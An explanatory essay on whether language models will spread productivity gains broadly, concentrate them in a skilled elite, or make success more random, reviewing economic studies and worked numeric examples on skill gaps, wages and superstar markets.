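# Who gains from language models: broad productivity growth, a skilled elite, or random success

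## Three scenarios and the data that would tell them apart

A language model is an AI system that produces text or code in response to instructions, called prompts. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. People can ask the same model for a business plan, a legal memo or a phone app. Access costs little or nothing. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in mid-2026, most of them without paying, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026).

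Economists and commentators disagree about whose income language models will raise. In the broad-gains scenario, most people produce more, and their order from weakest to strongest changes little. In the skilled-elite scenario, a small group that uses the models well gets most of the gains. In the random-success scenario, earlier skill predicts success less well and luck matters more, so people of ordinary ability have a better chance than before.

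All three views are compatible with AI making the economy larger, but they lead to different practical advice. If a skilled elite is going to get the gains, a school-leaver should spend hundreds of hours practising with the tools. If success is becoming more random, it may be wiser to make many small attempts.

### Who expects what

In September 2023, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School made an early case in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that AI levels skills; the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the central passage. Mollick and eight colleagues had given consultants at the Boston Consulting Group 18 business tasks, ranging from analysis to persuasion. With help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test raised the quality of their work by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. The gap between the two halves' averages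 shrank from 22% to 4%. Mollick added similar results from writing, law and customer service. In the law study, students near the bottom of the class caught up with those at the top, whose own work got slightly worse with AI. He explained that AI sets a floor under the quality of work, so people's own skill at the task matters much less.

A narrowing of the gap in output between weaker and stronger workers is usually called compression. Mollick did not assume that it would last. He wrote that the systems of 2023 were perhaps too weak to help the best performers, or that the best performers perhaps needed more practice with them. If so, AI might later work as an "escalator", on which everybody rises and relative positions stay much the same, as in the broad-gains scenario. He also allowed that some people might be very good at working with AI and improve by orders of magnitude while others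 gained a little. This "kingmaker" case closely matches the skilled-elite scenario. He did not describe an outcome in which success is a matter of luck.

Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, described pairs of better and worse futures. In their lower-inequality future, AI helps the least experienced workers most, and employers share the gain with them. If a novice resolves a third more calls at the old wage, the gain goes to the employer instead. Data on the share of national income paid to workers would help show how much of the gain goes to owners. In their higher-inequality future, firms use AI to replace people, even for writing and images, which economists had long considered hard to automate. Wages fall for many, and displaced workers crowd into low-paid service jobs below a small, highly skilled elite. They did not forecast mass unemployment.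 They treated productivity as a separate question with its own pair of futures, so a fast-growing economy could become either more or less equal. They thought the worse future in each pair was the path of least resistance.

The economist Glenn Loury (2026) asks whether AI complements intelligence or substitutes for it. If it complements intelligence, able people use it to do more and pull further ahead. If it substitutes for intelligence, being especially clever is worth less. Loury compares substitution to eyeglasses, which stopped poor eyesight from shutting people out of reading, driving and fine craftsmanship without giving anyone exceptional vision.

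Since then the view that AI divides the best from the rest has reached the news. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warned of a new inequality of "AI fluency" and cited an Anthropic analysis of more than a million conversations. People who had used Claude for six months or longer had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations than newcomers. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that sophisticated users may just have signed up first. Even taken at face value, a 10% edge is far short of a difference of orders of magnitude, and it would create a class divide only in a market where small differences in quality lead to very large differences in pay. In July 2026 Axios described a ladder of free users, paying users, power users, preview users and insiders. Some people are higher up because they are skilled, and others because a company gave them early access, which they could not have earned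 through practice.

The closest research to the random-success scenario is a study of hiring, Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). It uses records from Freelancer.com, an online market where firms hire people for one-off coding jobs and applicants send a short written proposal and a price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, but less for abler workers, so employers could treat a well-tailored proposal as a sign of ability. Making a proposal more tailored by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. After language models spread, that advantage shrank sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

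Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to model the market and simulated what happens when proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Luck is only part of the cause. Employers who cannot judge ability rely more on price, and abler workers tend to have higher costs, so cheaper, weaker bidders win more often. Ability still matters less to who succeeds, which is the core of the random-success scenario. Nobody's output improved in the simulation, average wages fell by 5%, and the combined gain to workers and employers fell by 1%.

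### Two meanings of "equalising"

People call AI equalising or democratising because of both kinds of result. Mollick's consultants became more alike in what they could produce, and the weaker freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation became more likely to be picked. Compression brings people's results closer together, though the weakest person may well remain the weakest. Random success changes who wins and who loses but keeps the gap between them the same or widens it, as in a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance and the results are extremely unequal.

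In a simple example, five people, A to E, produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units a month. After language models arrive, their average output rises by 30%, from 6 to 7.8. The rise could take any of the forms below. The last column gives the rank correlation with the original order, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Top divided by median | Rank correlation with "before" |
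|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | – |
| Broad gains | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 13 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Skilled elite | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Random success | 4 | 19 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Compression | 7 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 1 |

With broad gains, everyone produces 30% more. With an elite, E gets the whole increase and the other four produce the same as before. With random success, B rises from 4 to 19, A doubles, and the three people who used to be ahead all produce less. Compression raises A from 2 to 7 and lowers E's output slightly. Because it keeps the original order and raises four people out of five, it counts under the definitions above as a form of broad gains in which the weak gain most.

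Average output is 7.8 every time. A statistical office that published only average productivity would report the same 30% improvement in all four worlds.

Figures on inequality are more informative because they can identify compression, where the top person produces barely more than the middle one. But they can't distinguish a skilled elite from random success. Those two rows contain the same five numbers in a different order, so any statistic calculated from one year's outputs is the same for both, including the top person's share of the total, which is 49%. Telling them apart requires data on what each person produced before and after language models.

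The difference is large for the people involved. If the five random-success amounts are randomly reassigned each year, everyone's average moves towards 7.8. After ten years, the standard deviation of the five people's averages is about 1.9, compared with 5.9 in any single year. In the skilled-elite scenario it is still 5.9 after ten years, because E wins every year.

B's success looks like luck, but perhaps B was mediocre at the old work and is gifted at using language models. In that case B will produce 19 again next year and the year after, and belongs in the skilled elite. A single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish luck from this kind of skill, so researchers need data from at least two periods after language models arrived to see whether the same people succeed again.

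Something similar may already be happening in education. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI opened a new gap between students who interact with it well and those who do not. The paper also reports that AI narrowed the gaps by grades and prior knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gain from AI did not differ measurably by grade average, so that gap stayed about the same. The narrowing by prior knowledge appeared in exploratory analysis, and the main statistical test did not confirm it. The new gap is the result that matters for B. A study that ranked these students only by their old grades could mistake the effect of a new skill for noise.

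### What each scenario would leave in the data

The example covers one occupation and one measure of output, but real data are more varied. In the table below, persistence is the extent to which people who succeed in one period also succeed in the next.

| Measure | Broad gains | Skilled elite | Random success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | Rises | Rises, because of a few people | Rises if people make more attempts; can fall if buyers choose worse |
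| Gap within an occupation | Unchanged in proportion, or narrower with compression | Wider | As wide or wider, with people changing places |
| Top income divided by median income | Changes little, or falls with compression | Rises | Can rise just as much |
| Link between earlier skill and later success | Strong | Strong, though skill with language models may displace older skills | Weak |
| Persistence | High | High | Low |
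| New products against products that sell | Both rise | Many more products; the same few makers get the sales | Many more products, few more that sell; the makers of those keep changing |

Performance gaps within an occupation can narrow while incomes spread apart, and much confusion in the public argument comes from mistaking one measure for the other. Guy Lichtinger explains in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* why the two can differ. The well-known experiments give everybody the same task, but people in real firms do different ones. A first-year associate in a law firm drafts memos, which language models do well, while a partner looks after clients. An experiment in which both drafted memos would show the associate catching up, but it would miss the firm's possible decision that it needs fewer associates. AI may also raise output most in occupations that already pay well, which would widen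 income gaps across the economy even as gaps close inside each occupation. Lichtinger notes that if AI instead lowers the expertise a well-paid occupation demands, more people can enter it, and their competition holds down pay at the top. He regards the net effect as an open question. A narrowing gap in an experiment is therefore good evidence about the table's second row, the occupational gap, but weak evidence about the third, incomes.

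Under both the skilled-elite and random-success scenarios, the fraction of new products that sell should collapse, because language models make it easier to write another app or book but don't give buyers more time to use them. It is more informative to look at who makes the products that do sell. Sales that go to makers who were already selling, or who keep selling year after year, suggest an elite, while constant turnover among the successful makers suggests luck, perhaps because buyers copy one another's choices and so magnify small accidents.

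Persistence is the most telling row and the most laborious to fill in. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, show what the work involves. They followed programmers on GitHub, a site where people publish code, and looked at packages, which are pieces of code that other software builds on. They measured a contribution's success by how many other packages came to depend on it. Then they asked how well the success of one contribution predicts the success of the same person's later ones, and fitted the curve

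r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where r(k) is the correlation between two works k places apart in a career. The second term shrinks as k grows, because ρ is less than 1. It captures momentum, the temporary lift that one hit gives to the next few works. A never fades. It is the share of the variation in success that goes with a lasting personal advantage, and Ibrahim and Zaki are careful to say that this advantage may consist of visibility and position on the platform as much as skill. If AI spreads success around, A should fall. If AI favours those already ahead, A should rise.

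For 421 programmers with careers both in 2015–2019 and after January 2023, A rose from 0.29 to 0.38. This rise fits the skilled-elite scenario, but it could also come from the programmers growing older, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same comparison on an earlier group whose two periods both came years before ChatGPT. In that group A rose by 0.06. The difference between the two rises was about 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23, and Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that they can detect no change in who stays on top. The interval is wide enough that the data cannot exclude a fall of 0.2, which would remove most of the lasting advantage the group started with.

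The design also can't fully test the random-success scenario, because it only compares people who had careers before language models with the same people afterwards. Under that scenario, newcomers should be at the top, but the design would leave out someone who published a first package in 2024 and overtook everyone in the sample. A fuller test would take the top tenth by revenue or use in each year and count how many were not in it the year before. It would also need the same count for years before 2022, since the top of any market has some turnover.

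### More than one scenario at once

Different jobs in the same economy may follow different scenarios. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) expect the outcome to depend on what separates good workers from weak ones in a given job. If the difference is in prediction, such as guessing what is wrong with a caller's account, AI supplies the prediction and weak workers catch up. If it is in judgment, meaning the ability to tell which of several suggestions is worth having, AI gives better judges more to work with and the gap widens. They cite call-centre staff as an example of the first pattern and a university debating competition as an example of the second. In the competition, AI made strong debaters 12% more likely to win and changed little for weak ones.

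The pattern may also change over time. Loury expects AI to widen inequality first, with any equalising effect coming later as people learn the skills that have become valuable. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that inequality could instead narrow first and widen later. It questions whether the levelling results, which come from people using AI as a tool, would hold for agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole workflows with little human input. The consultants Mollick studied in 2023 were typing prompts into GPT-4. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and the 2023 results don't establish how much these systems help strong or weak workers.

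One scenario can cause another in the same market. On Freelancer.com, language models let every applicant send a polished, well-tailored proposal, so proposals gave employers little basis for choosing among applicants. Data on proposal quality alone would show compression, while data on hiring alone would look much closer to random success.

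## Why the same tool can narrow or widen gaps between workers

Loury asks whether AI complements intelligence or substitutes for it, and it can do both at once. A spelling checker substitutes for knowing how to spell, which makes that skill less valuable. It also complements good ideas, making them more valuable because people who spell poorly can now get them into print. Most jobs call for several skills, so the same tool can replace some of a worker's skills and raise the value of the rest.

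In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) use a small model to work out what experiments with AI can tell us about inequality. In their model, whether a tool narrows or widens the gaps between workers depends on whether the people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the others, and on how good the tool is compared with the people using it.

### Two workers and two tasks

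In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker has a level of skill in each task. The tool has a level too. Workers do a task themselves if they are better at it than the tool, and hand it over if the tool is better. When a job consists of two equally weighted tasks, a worker's output is

output = √(skill in task 1 × skill in task 2)

where the skill is the tool's level if the worker has handed the task over. Multiplying the two skills makes the tasks complements. Getting better at analysis is worth more to a consultant who can also explain the result to a client.

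Suppose a strong worker has skill 4 in task 1 and skill 8 in task 2, and a weak worker has skills 1 and 2. The strong worker produces √32, or 5.66, and the weak worker produces √2, or 1.41. A tool then becomes available that can do only task 1, and its skill at that task rises over time.

| Tool's level at task 1 | Strong worker (4, 8) | Weak worker (1, 2) | Gap | Strong divided by weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
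| No tool | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 2 | 3.66 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Up to level 4, only the weak worker has any use for the tool, and the output gap falls from 4.24 to 2.83. Past level 4, the strong worker also hands over task 1, so the two differ only in task 2. The strong worker scores 8 there and the weak worker 2, so each further improvement in the tool adds more to the strong worker's output. At level 9 the gap is back to 4.24. By then each worker has gained 2.83 units since the tool arrived, which triples the weak worker's output and raises the strong worker's by half.

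The ratio of the two workers' outputs, by contrast, falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, because better tools multiply both outputs by the same factor. At level 16, one researcher could accurately report that the strong worker's lead had halved as a ratio, while another could report that it had grown by a third in units.

The gap widens again only because the tasks are complements. If output were the average of the two skills, the gap would start at 4.5, fall to 3 by the time the tool reached level 4, and stay there as the tool improved further. If tools did the whole job, with a level-9 tool for each task, both workers would produce 9 and the gap would disappear. But most jobs keep some tasks that no tool does, and differences in workers' skill at those tasks then determine who produces more.

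Under this formula, when the strong worker is better at both tasks, any tool that helps the strong worker raises the weak worker's output by at least as large a percentage. A skilled elite could still gain more units of output, but it could gain a larger percentage only if each worker were better at a different task, or if the tool worked better for some users than for others. This model assumes the tool has the same level for every user, which excludes the second possibility. Whether that is realistic depends on how much skill people need to prompt a language model well.

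### When the weaker worker is better at something

Now suppose the first worker has a skill of 4 at task 1 and 1 at task 2, while the second has 1 and 2. The first produces 2 and the second 1.41, a gap of 0.59, although the second is better at task 2.

A level-2 tool for task 2 lifts the first worker to √(4 × 2), or 2.83, but doesn't help the second worker, who is already at level 2. The gap between them more than doubles, to 1.41. A level-4 tool for task 1 doesn't help the first worker, but it lifts the second to 2.83, ahead of the first.

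If the tool for task 1 improves gradually, the gap between the two workers closes when the tool's level reaches 2. At a level of about 3.3, the second worker leads by 0.59, the same margin by which the first used to lead. A researcher who compared only the size of the gap before and after would conclude that nothing had changed.

The second worker now leads because the job rewards a skill that used to matter less. The model includes no luck, so the second worker should lead again next year, even though the reversal could look like random success.

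Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the verbal and mathematics scores of about 1,600 young Americans on the SAT, a university entrance test. When they grouped people by the work they later did, the correlation was close to 0.8 in some lines of work, including food preparation and administrative services, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the information sector and legal services. They found no industry or occupation in which it was negative. In the model, gaps between workers narrow when skills are positively correlated and the tool is better than the weakest workers but worse than the best. This case fits most of the experiments so far.

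Test scores are a rough guide to the tasks people do at work, though, and the pattern inside a single firm may differ from the pattern in the population. Firms tend to hire people of similar overall ability, so a colleague who is better at one task tends to be worse at the other, even if the two skills go together among people in general. For example, one colleague might have skills of 2 and 8 and another 8 and 2, so that each produces 4. If both get a level-4 tool for task 1, the first's output rises to 5.66 while the second's stays at 4. The same product could therefore widen gaps in an elite consultancy and narrow them in a trial with members of the public.

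### Which part of the job the tool takes over

The model works for any two tasks, so applying it requires knowing which parts of a real job language models do well. Agrawal and colleagues use a distinction from decision theory between prediction, which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, and judgment, which assigns values to them. A doctor who estimates a 10% chance that a lump is cancer is making a prediction. Deciding whether that chance justifies an unpleasant biopsy takes judgment, and two doctors who agree on the 10% may disagree about the biopsy.

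Their call-centre example fits the upper rows of the table. The debating competition, where only the strong gained much, is harder to fit. In Benzell and Myers's model, any tool that helps a worker who is better at everything also helps the weaker worker. Agrawal and colleagues' explanation also assumes that the value of the tool's output depends on the judgment of the person who receives it.

They also apply the distinction to countries. If AI makes up for differences in how well workers predict, call-centre and back-office wages in India might rise relative to those in the United States. If it mostly raises the value of judgment, high-value work might concentrate further in places that already have many people with that skill, such as American innovation hubs. Both could happen at once, and they expect global inequality to deepen if the second effect is larger.

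Pay depends on how many other people can do a job, not only on how much a worker produces. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) ranks tasks from least to most expert and assumes that a worker who can do a task can also do every easier one. It also assumes that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. When a machine takes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. When a machine takes the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and the newcomers hold down pay.

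Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still did the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the pricing and record-keeping that had required training, but still did the counting and stocking.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
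| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They scored the expertise of tasks by how often job descriptions used uncommon words tied to a particular field. Where the remaining work became more expert, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to other occupations. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks grew in both jobs and pay. Their data can't fully settle why employment fell. They attribute it to a shortage of qualified people, but acknowledge that higher productivity might instead have saturated demand for the work.

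Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the idea to AI. Routine coding is the easy part of a senior software engineer's job, so handing it to AI leaves more time for design, but it is the most skilled part of a junior's job. They expect senior engineers' productivity and pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, while more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field. In medicine, AI might instead narrow the pay gap if it can diagnose complex conditions. Doctors may lose some of their pay advantage, while nurse practitioners could earn more if the rules change to let them take on work they are now barred from doing.

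The two-worker table illustrates how a narrower gap can hurt the strong worker even when that worker's output does not change. At level 4 the strong worker still produces 5.66, but an employer now has a cheaper alternative who produces 2.83 instead of 1.41. However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one task can raise the value of many workers' other skills and so let more people into good jobs. Whether that counts as broad gains depends on who was already in the occupation.

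### An assistant or a colleague

An AI system that answers a worker's questions may have a very different effect from one that does the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares the two in a model of how firms organise expertise.

Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 and faces problems whose difficulty varies unpredictably on the same scale. Someone with knowledge 0.6 can solve six in ten problems alone. People with less knowledge become workers, who handle routine cases, and people with more become solvers, who help workers when they get stuck. If helping takes half as long as handling a case, one solver can support four workers with knowledge 0.5, or ten with knowledge 0.8, because more knowledgeable workers need help less often. A solver's pay therefore depends on how good the workers are, and the workers' output depends on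 how much the solver knows.

AI enters this economy as any number of copies with the same fixed knowledge. In one version, the copies can only give advice. The least knowledgeable people gain most, since they get cheap help with hard problems and AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people may gain or lose, because AI competes with them as an adviser.

In the other version, the AI copies are autonomous, so they can handle cases as well as advise. The outcome then depends on the AI's level of knowledge. In one of Ide and Talamàs's examples, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and the AI's level is 0.425, about that of a middling worker. The best solvers switch to supervising AI copies, so human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers than before, and only people near the top earn more. If the AI's level matches a solver's, people at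 the bottom also gain because they get expert advice, and people at the top still gain by leaving routine cases to the AI.

In the model, people who know about as much as the AI lose. There are so many copies of the AI that some work alone, and the price of renting a copy falls to the value of what it can produce that way. Firms won't pay a person with the same knowledge more than that. As the AI improves, the losses shift to more knowledgeable workers. The gains are therefore not broad, but they don't quite fit the skilled-elite scenario either, because the winners at the top owe their position to what they know about the work, and people at the bottom may also gain.

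Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a rule restricting AI to giving advice would make pay more equal but the economy smaller. Ide and Talamàs state that this result assumes abundant computing power and no unemployment. The most knowledgeable people also gain only if AI has less knowledge than they do, and they lose if it has as much.

This distinction is a reason to doubt that agents will narrow gaps between workers as assistants did in the best-known experiments, because assistants are the version that favours weaker workers. Real systems fall somewhere between the two.

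### An estimate for the whole economy

None of these models gives a figure for wages. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives one, using a much larger model of the American labour market. In the model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), choose among 93 groups of occupations, and learn on the job by doing tasks slightly too hard for them. Althoff and Reichardt used a survey that has followed a cohort of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay.

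In one model, AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at it, automation does it without a person, and simplification lowers the skill it requires. Simplification is the one that matters for inequality. On a skill scale from 1 to 7, someone one point short of what a task requires is about 4% less productive at it, and someone two points short is about 16% less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by a point, the person who was two points short recovers most of the loss, and the person who already met the requirement gains nothing.

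In one study's moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% in the long run. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, compared with 13% if progress is slow and 33% if it is rapid. The lowest-paid workers gain the most, and the top 1% gain almost nothing. Verbal skill loses the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up better. On these figures, the gains are broad and wage gaps narrow, rather than a skilled elite gaining most.

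When Althoff and Reichardt remove simplification from their model, inequality rises slightly instead of falling. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI continuing to help less skilled workers more, and their evidence for that is mixed in quality. They asked language models, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate how far AI would change the skills needed for each of 19,530 tasks. They also cite the experiments with AI assistants, but by Ide and Talamàs's reasoning, those results may not apply to agents. Their most independent check uses job advertisements. In occupations where they predicted more simplification, the language of advertisements became less specialised after 2022, with no such trend before. This supports their prediction, though employers may also have changed how they write advertisements.

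The estimated average wage gain is more sensitive to assumptions than the estimated fall in inequality. The main estimate assumes that everyone adopts AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt used surveys of AI use at work in 2024 to estimate how high the cost of adoption would have to be to explain why so many people were not using it. They arrived at 22% to 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for those who learn least easily. Including that cost shrinks the average gain from 28% to 0.3%, while the wage ratio still falls by 15%. The cost has probably fallen since 2024, so 0.3% looks too low for the long run, but the range is very wide. Revisions to the paper have also changed the headline figure. Fox Business' *AI raises average wages by 21%* reported on an earlier version.

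The model also favours a mild result by assuming that workers who lose one job always find another, and by counting only wages, not the profits of people who own companies or computing equipment. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) presents a rival model with no separate role for simplification. In that model, automation changes how much each task matters within a job, so a worker gains or loses depending on whether he or she is good at the tasks that remain. Freund and Mann find large effects on earnings that differ widely between workers.

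### What the simple model leaves out

Benzell and Myers chose to study output in a fixed job because that is what experiments measure. Moving from output to income requires prices, which can change the answer. Suppose the strong and weak workers in the table are the only suppliers of some service, and customers always spend the same total on it. Before the tool, the strong worker sells 80% of the output and takes 80% of the money. With a level-4 tool, that share falls to 67%. The strong worker produces as much as before but earns 17% less, while the weak worker earns 67% more. At level 9 the gap in output is back to its old size, but the money is still split 67 to 33. In this market, the widening output gap in the lower rows of the table would not affect incomes. If customers instead bought much more as the price fell, some of the widening would show up in incomes.

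The model also holds the list of tasks fixed, while employers can rearrange jobs and new kinds of work appear. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises evidence that new work pays a premium because few people have the expertise it needs. This is a reason to doubt forecasts in which AI only removes tasks, but new expertise usually benefits people other than those whose tasks disappear.

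Treating skills as fixed also leaves out how people learn on the job, an omission that may matter most for young workers. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which junior jobs lead to more productive senior ones. Automating the junior tasks shifts earnings to later in life, which makes these careers less attractive, so fewer people enter them and there are eventually fewer experienced workers. If the automation saved little money, the economy ends up producing less than before. Althoff and Reichardt find a milder version of this effect, because workers learn less from simplified tasks. Autor and Thompson are more hopeful that other forms of training will fill the gap, and point to medical residencies and apprenticeships, where novices already gain experience under supervision. Such arrangements take time to build. An experiment that lasts a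 few hours or weeks would miss the loss of experienced workers.

Even for output in a fixed job, a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next. The gap between the two workers would fall from 4.24 to 3.66 with a level-2 tool and to 2.83 with a level-4 tool. By level 9 it would be back where it started, although extending the earlier trend would suggest near equality before long. In many of the cases Benzell and Myers studied, inequality likewise falls first and rises later.

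The division of labour between people and machines can also change faster than researchers can study it. For a short period in chess, a person working with a computer beat both the best people and the best computers. Then the computers improved and the human partner stopped adding anything. Autor and Thompson suspect that customer service, the setting of one of the most cited experiments, may be going the same way.

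Experiments would be more useful for forecasting if they recorded how well each participant and the tool did each part of the job. Researchers could then estimate which row of the table described their workers and whether the gap would narrow or widen as the tool improved. A finding that weaker workers gained more fits both the second row, where a better tool would narrow the gap further, and the fourth, where any further improvement would widen it.

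## Why similar work can earn very different rewards

Two people can do equally good work and earn very different amounts, because income also depends on how many buyers each one reaches and what else those buyers could choose. The economist Robert Frank, in *Being Rich Doesn't Mean You're More Hardworking*, gives the example of the tennis player Steffi Graf. She played about as well in the year after April 1993 as in the year before, but earned considerably more because her rival Monica Seles had left the tour after a spectator stabbed her.

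A fixed salary partly protects employees from such swings, so the theories in this section apply most strongly to people who sell apps, books or advice directly to the public. The theories also apply to a few employees, such as chief executives, whose decisions affect a whole company's profits.

### How a small edge becomes a large income

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income when two conditions hold. First, buyers must care enough about quality that more work can't make up for worse work, as two dull concerts don't add up to a good one. Second, one seller must be able to serve many buyers for little more than it costs to serve a few.

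Frank illustrated the theory with cellists in an interview with Nautilus. Suppose listeners would pay $20 to hear the best cellist and $19.95 to hear the second best. If each can play to 5,000 people a year and both fill their halls, they earn $100,000 and $99,750. Now suppose both make recordings, which cost nothing to copy, and ten million people want one. Even if the second cellist cuts the price almost to zero, the best can charge nearly five cents more and still sell to everyone. The best cellist earns almost $500,000 and the second earns nothing, though both play as they did before.

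The same arithmetic applies to executives. If one candidate for chief executive would raise a company's $10 billion in annual earnings by 3% more than another, the difference is worth $300 million. Frank points out that the better candidate would be a bargain at $100 million.

Frank thinks such markets are spreading. A review of his book in the New Statesman cites the music business, where the top 0.001% of song titles took 7% of sales in 2007 and 15% in 2011. A review for the Cato Institute questions the evidence that such markets are spreading more widely. Many occupations don't meet Rosen's second condition. For example, an electrician who is slightly better than the rest can still rewire only one house at a time.

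### What language models leave scarce

Software met that condition long before language models, because an extra copy of an app costs almost nothing to deliver. Language models instead cut the cost of making the app. They don't give buyers more time, or give an unknown seller a reputation or a way to reach customers. *Dream machine* (2026) puts daily media use at eleven or twelve hours per adult, roughly the same as a decade ago.

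Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, works out what happens when production gets cheaper and attention stays fixed. If all new products are equally good, then

attention per product = A / (B + z)

where A is the total attention available, B is the number of new products and z is the pull of whatever people already use. People keep launching products as long as the average one earns more than it costs to make.

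Suppose all the attention in a market is worth $10 million a year to sellers, and existing habits hold as much of that attention as 100 new products would. If a product costs $10,000 to make, 900 products enter and each earns $10,000. If language models cut the cost to $1,000, 9,900 products enter and each earns $1,000. The number of new products rises elevenfold but their total revenue rises only 10%, and the average maker's profit is zero in both cases.

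The zero follows from the assumption that people enter until no profit is left. Catovic, who works in the software industry, describes the paper as a synthesis of known theory, so it offers a prediction without testing it. The assumption of fixed attention also fits games or novels better than business tools, since a firm will pay for a program that reduces the time it spends on invoices. Buyers may gain from lower prices and more choice even when sellers on average don't.

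When AI-generated work dilutes a market, people who don't use AI can lose income too. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that revenue per book fell even among books with no detected AI text.

Work made with the same tool also tends to look alike. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) treats this as a cost that grows as more people use AI. The cost also depends on how concentrated AI outputs are, measured by the chance that two outputs picked at random are of the same type. If AI spreads its work evenly over ten types, the chance is 10%. If it puts 70% into one type and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the chance is 50%. A person whose work is as good as last year's can therefore earn less because more people now produce something similar.

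When buyers face many similar products, sellers' main difficulty is being found. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts a "barbell" market, in which AI supplies the cheap end at cost and human creators move into expensive, complex work. An established seller may have an easier time than either. Someone with 50,000 past customers on a mailing list benefits from cheaper production and can avoid much of the competition to be discovered. This would concentrate income in a small group, as in the skilled-elite scenario, but the group's advantage would be its existing audience.

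### When luck decides more of the result

The theories so far explain large rewards but not who gets them. The random-success scenario also requires winning to depend less on skill. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin explains how this could happen with what he calls the "paradox of skill", which he discussed with Knowledge at Wharton when his book *The Success Equation* came out. As people in a field get better, the differences between them shrink, so luck plays a larger part in who comes out ahead.

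If AI narrows differences in skill, luck could account for a much larger share of the differences in success. Let success be skill plus luck, where luck means everything that affects one attempt and doesn't carry over to the next. If skill and luck are unrelated, the variance of success (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 and luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. The total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and luck accounts for 20% of it. If AI cuts the standard deviation of skill to 0.25 and luck stays the same, the total is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125, and luck accounts for 80%.

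| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of skill | 1 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of luck | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance due to luck | 20% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of success | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Chance that the more skilled of two people does better | 85% | 65% |
| Chance that someone in the top decile is there again next time | 56% | 17% |

The last two rows assume that skill and luck both follow a bell curve. If luck decided everything, the final figure would be 10%.

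The gap between Mollick's stronger and weaker consultants narrowed by about as much in proportion as a cut from 1 to 0.25, but on tasks that the researchers had set. Someone running a business also has to choose what to make and find people who want it, and differences in those abilities may remain. Mauboussin's paradox describes fields in which nearly everyone has become good, but cheap tools also let in people who would never have competed before, and some of them will be much worse than the existing competitors. That would widen the spread of skill, and luck would then explain less of the difference in results.

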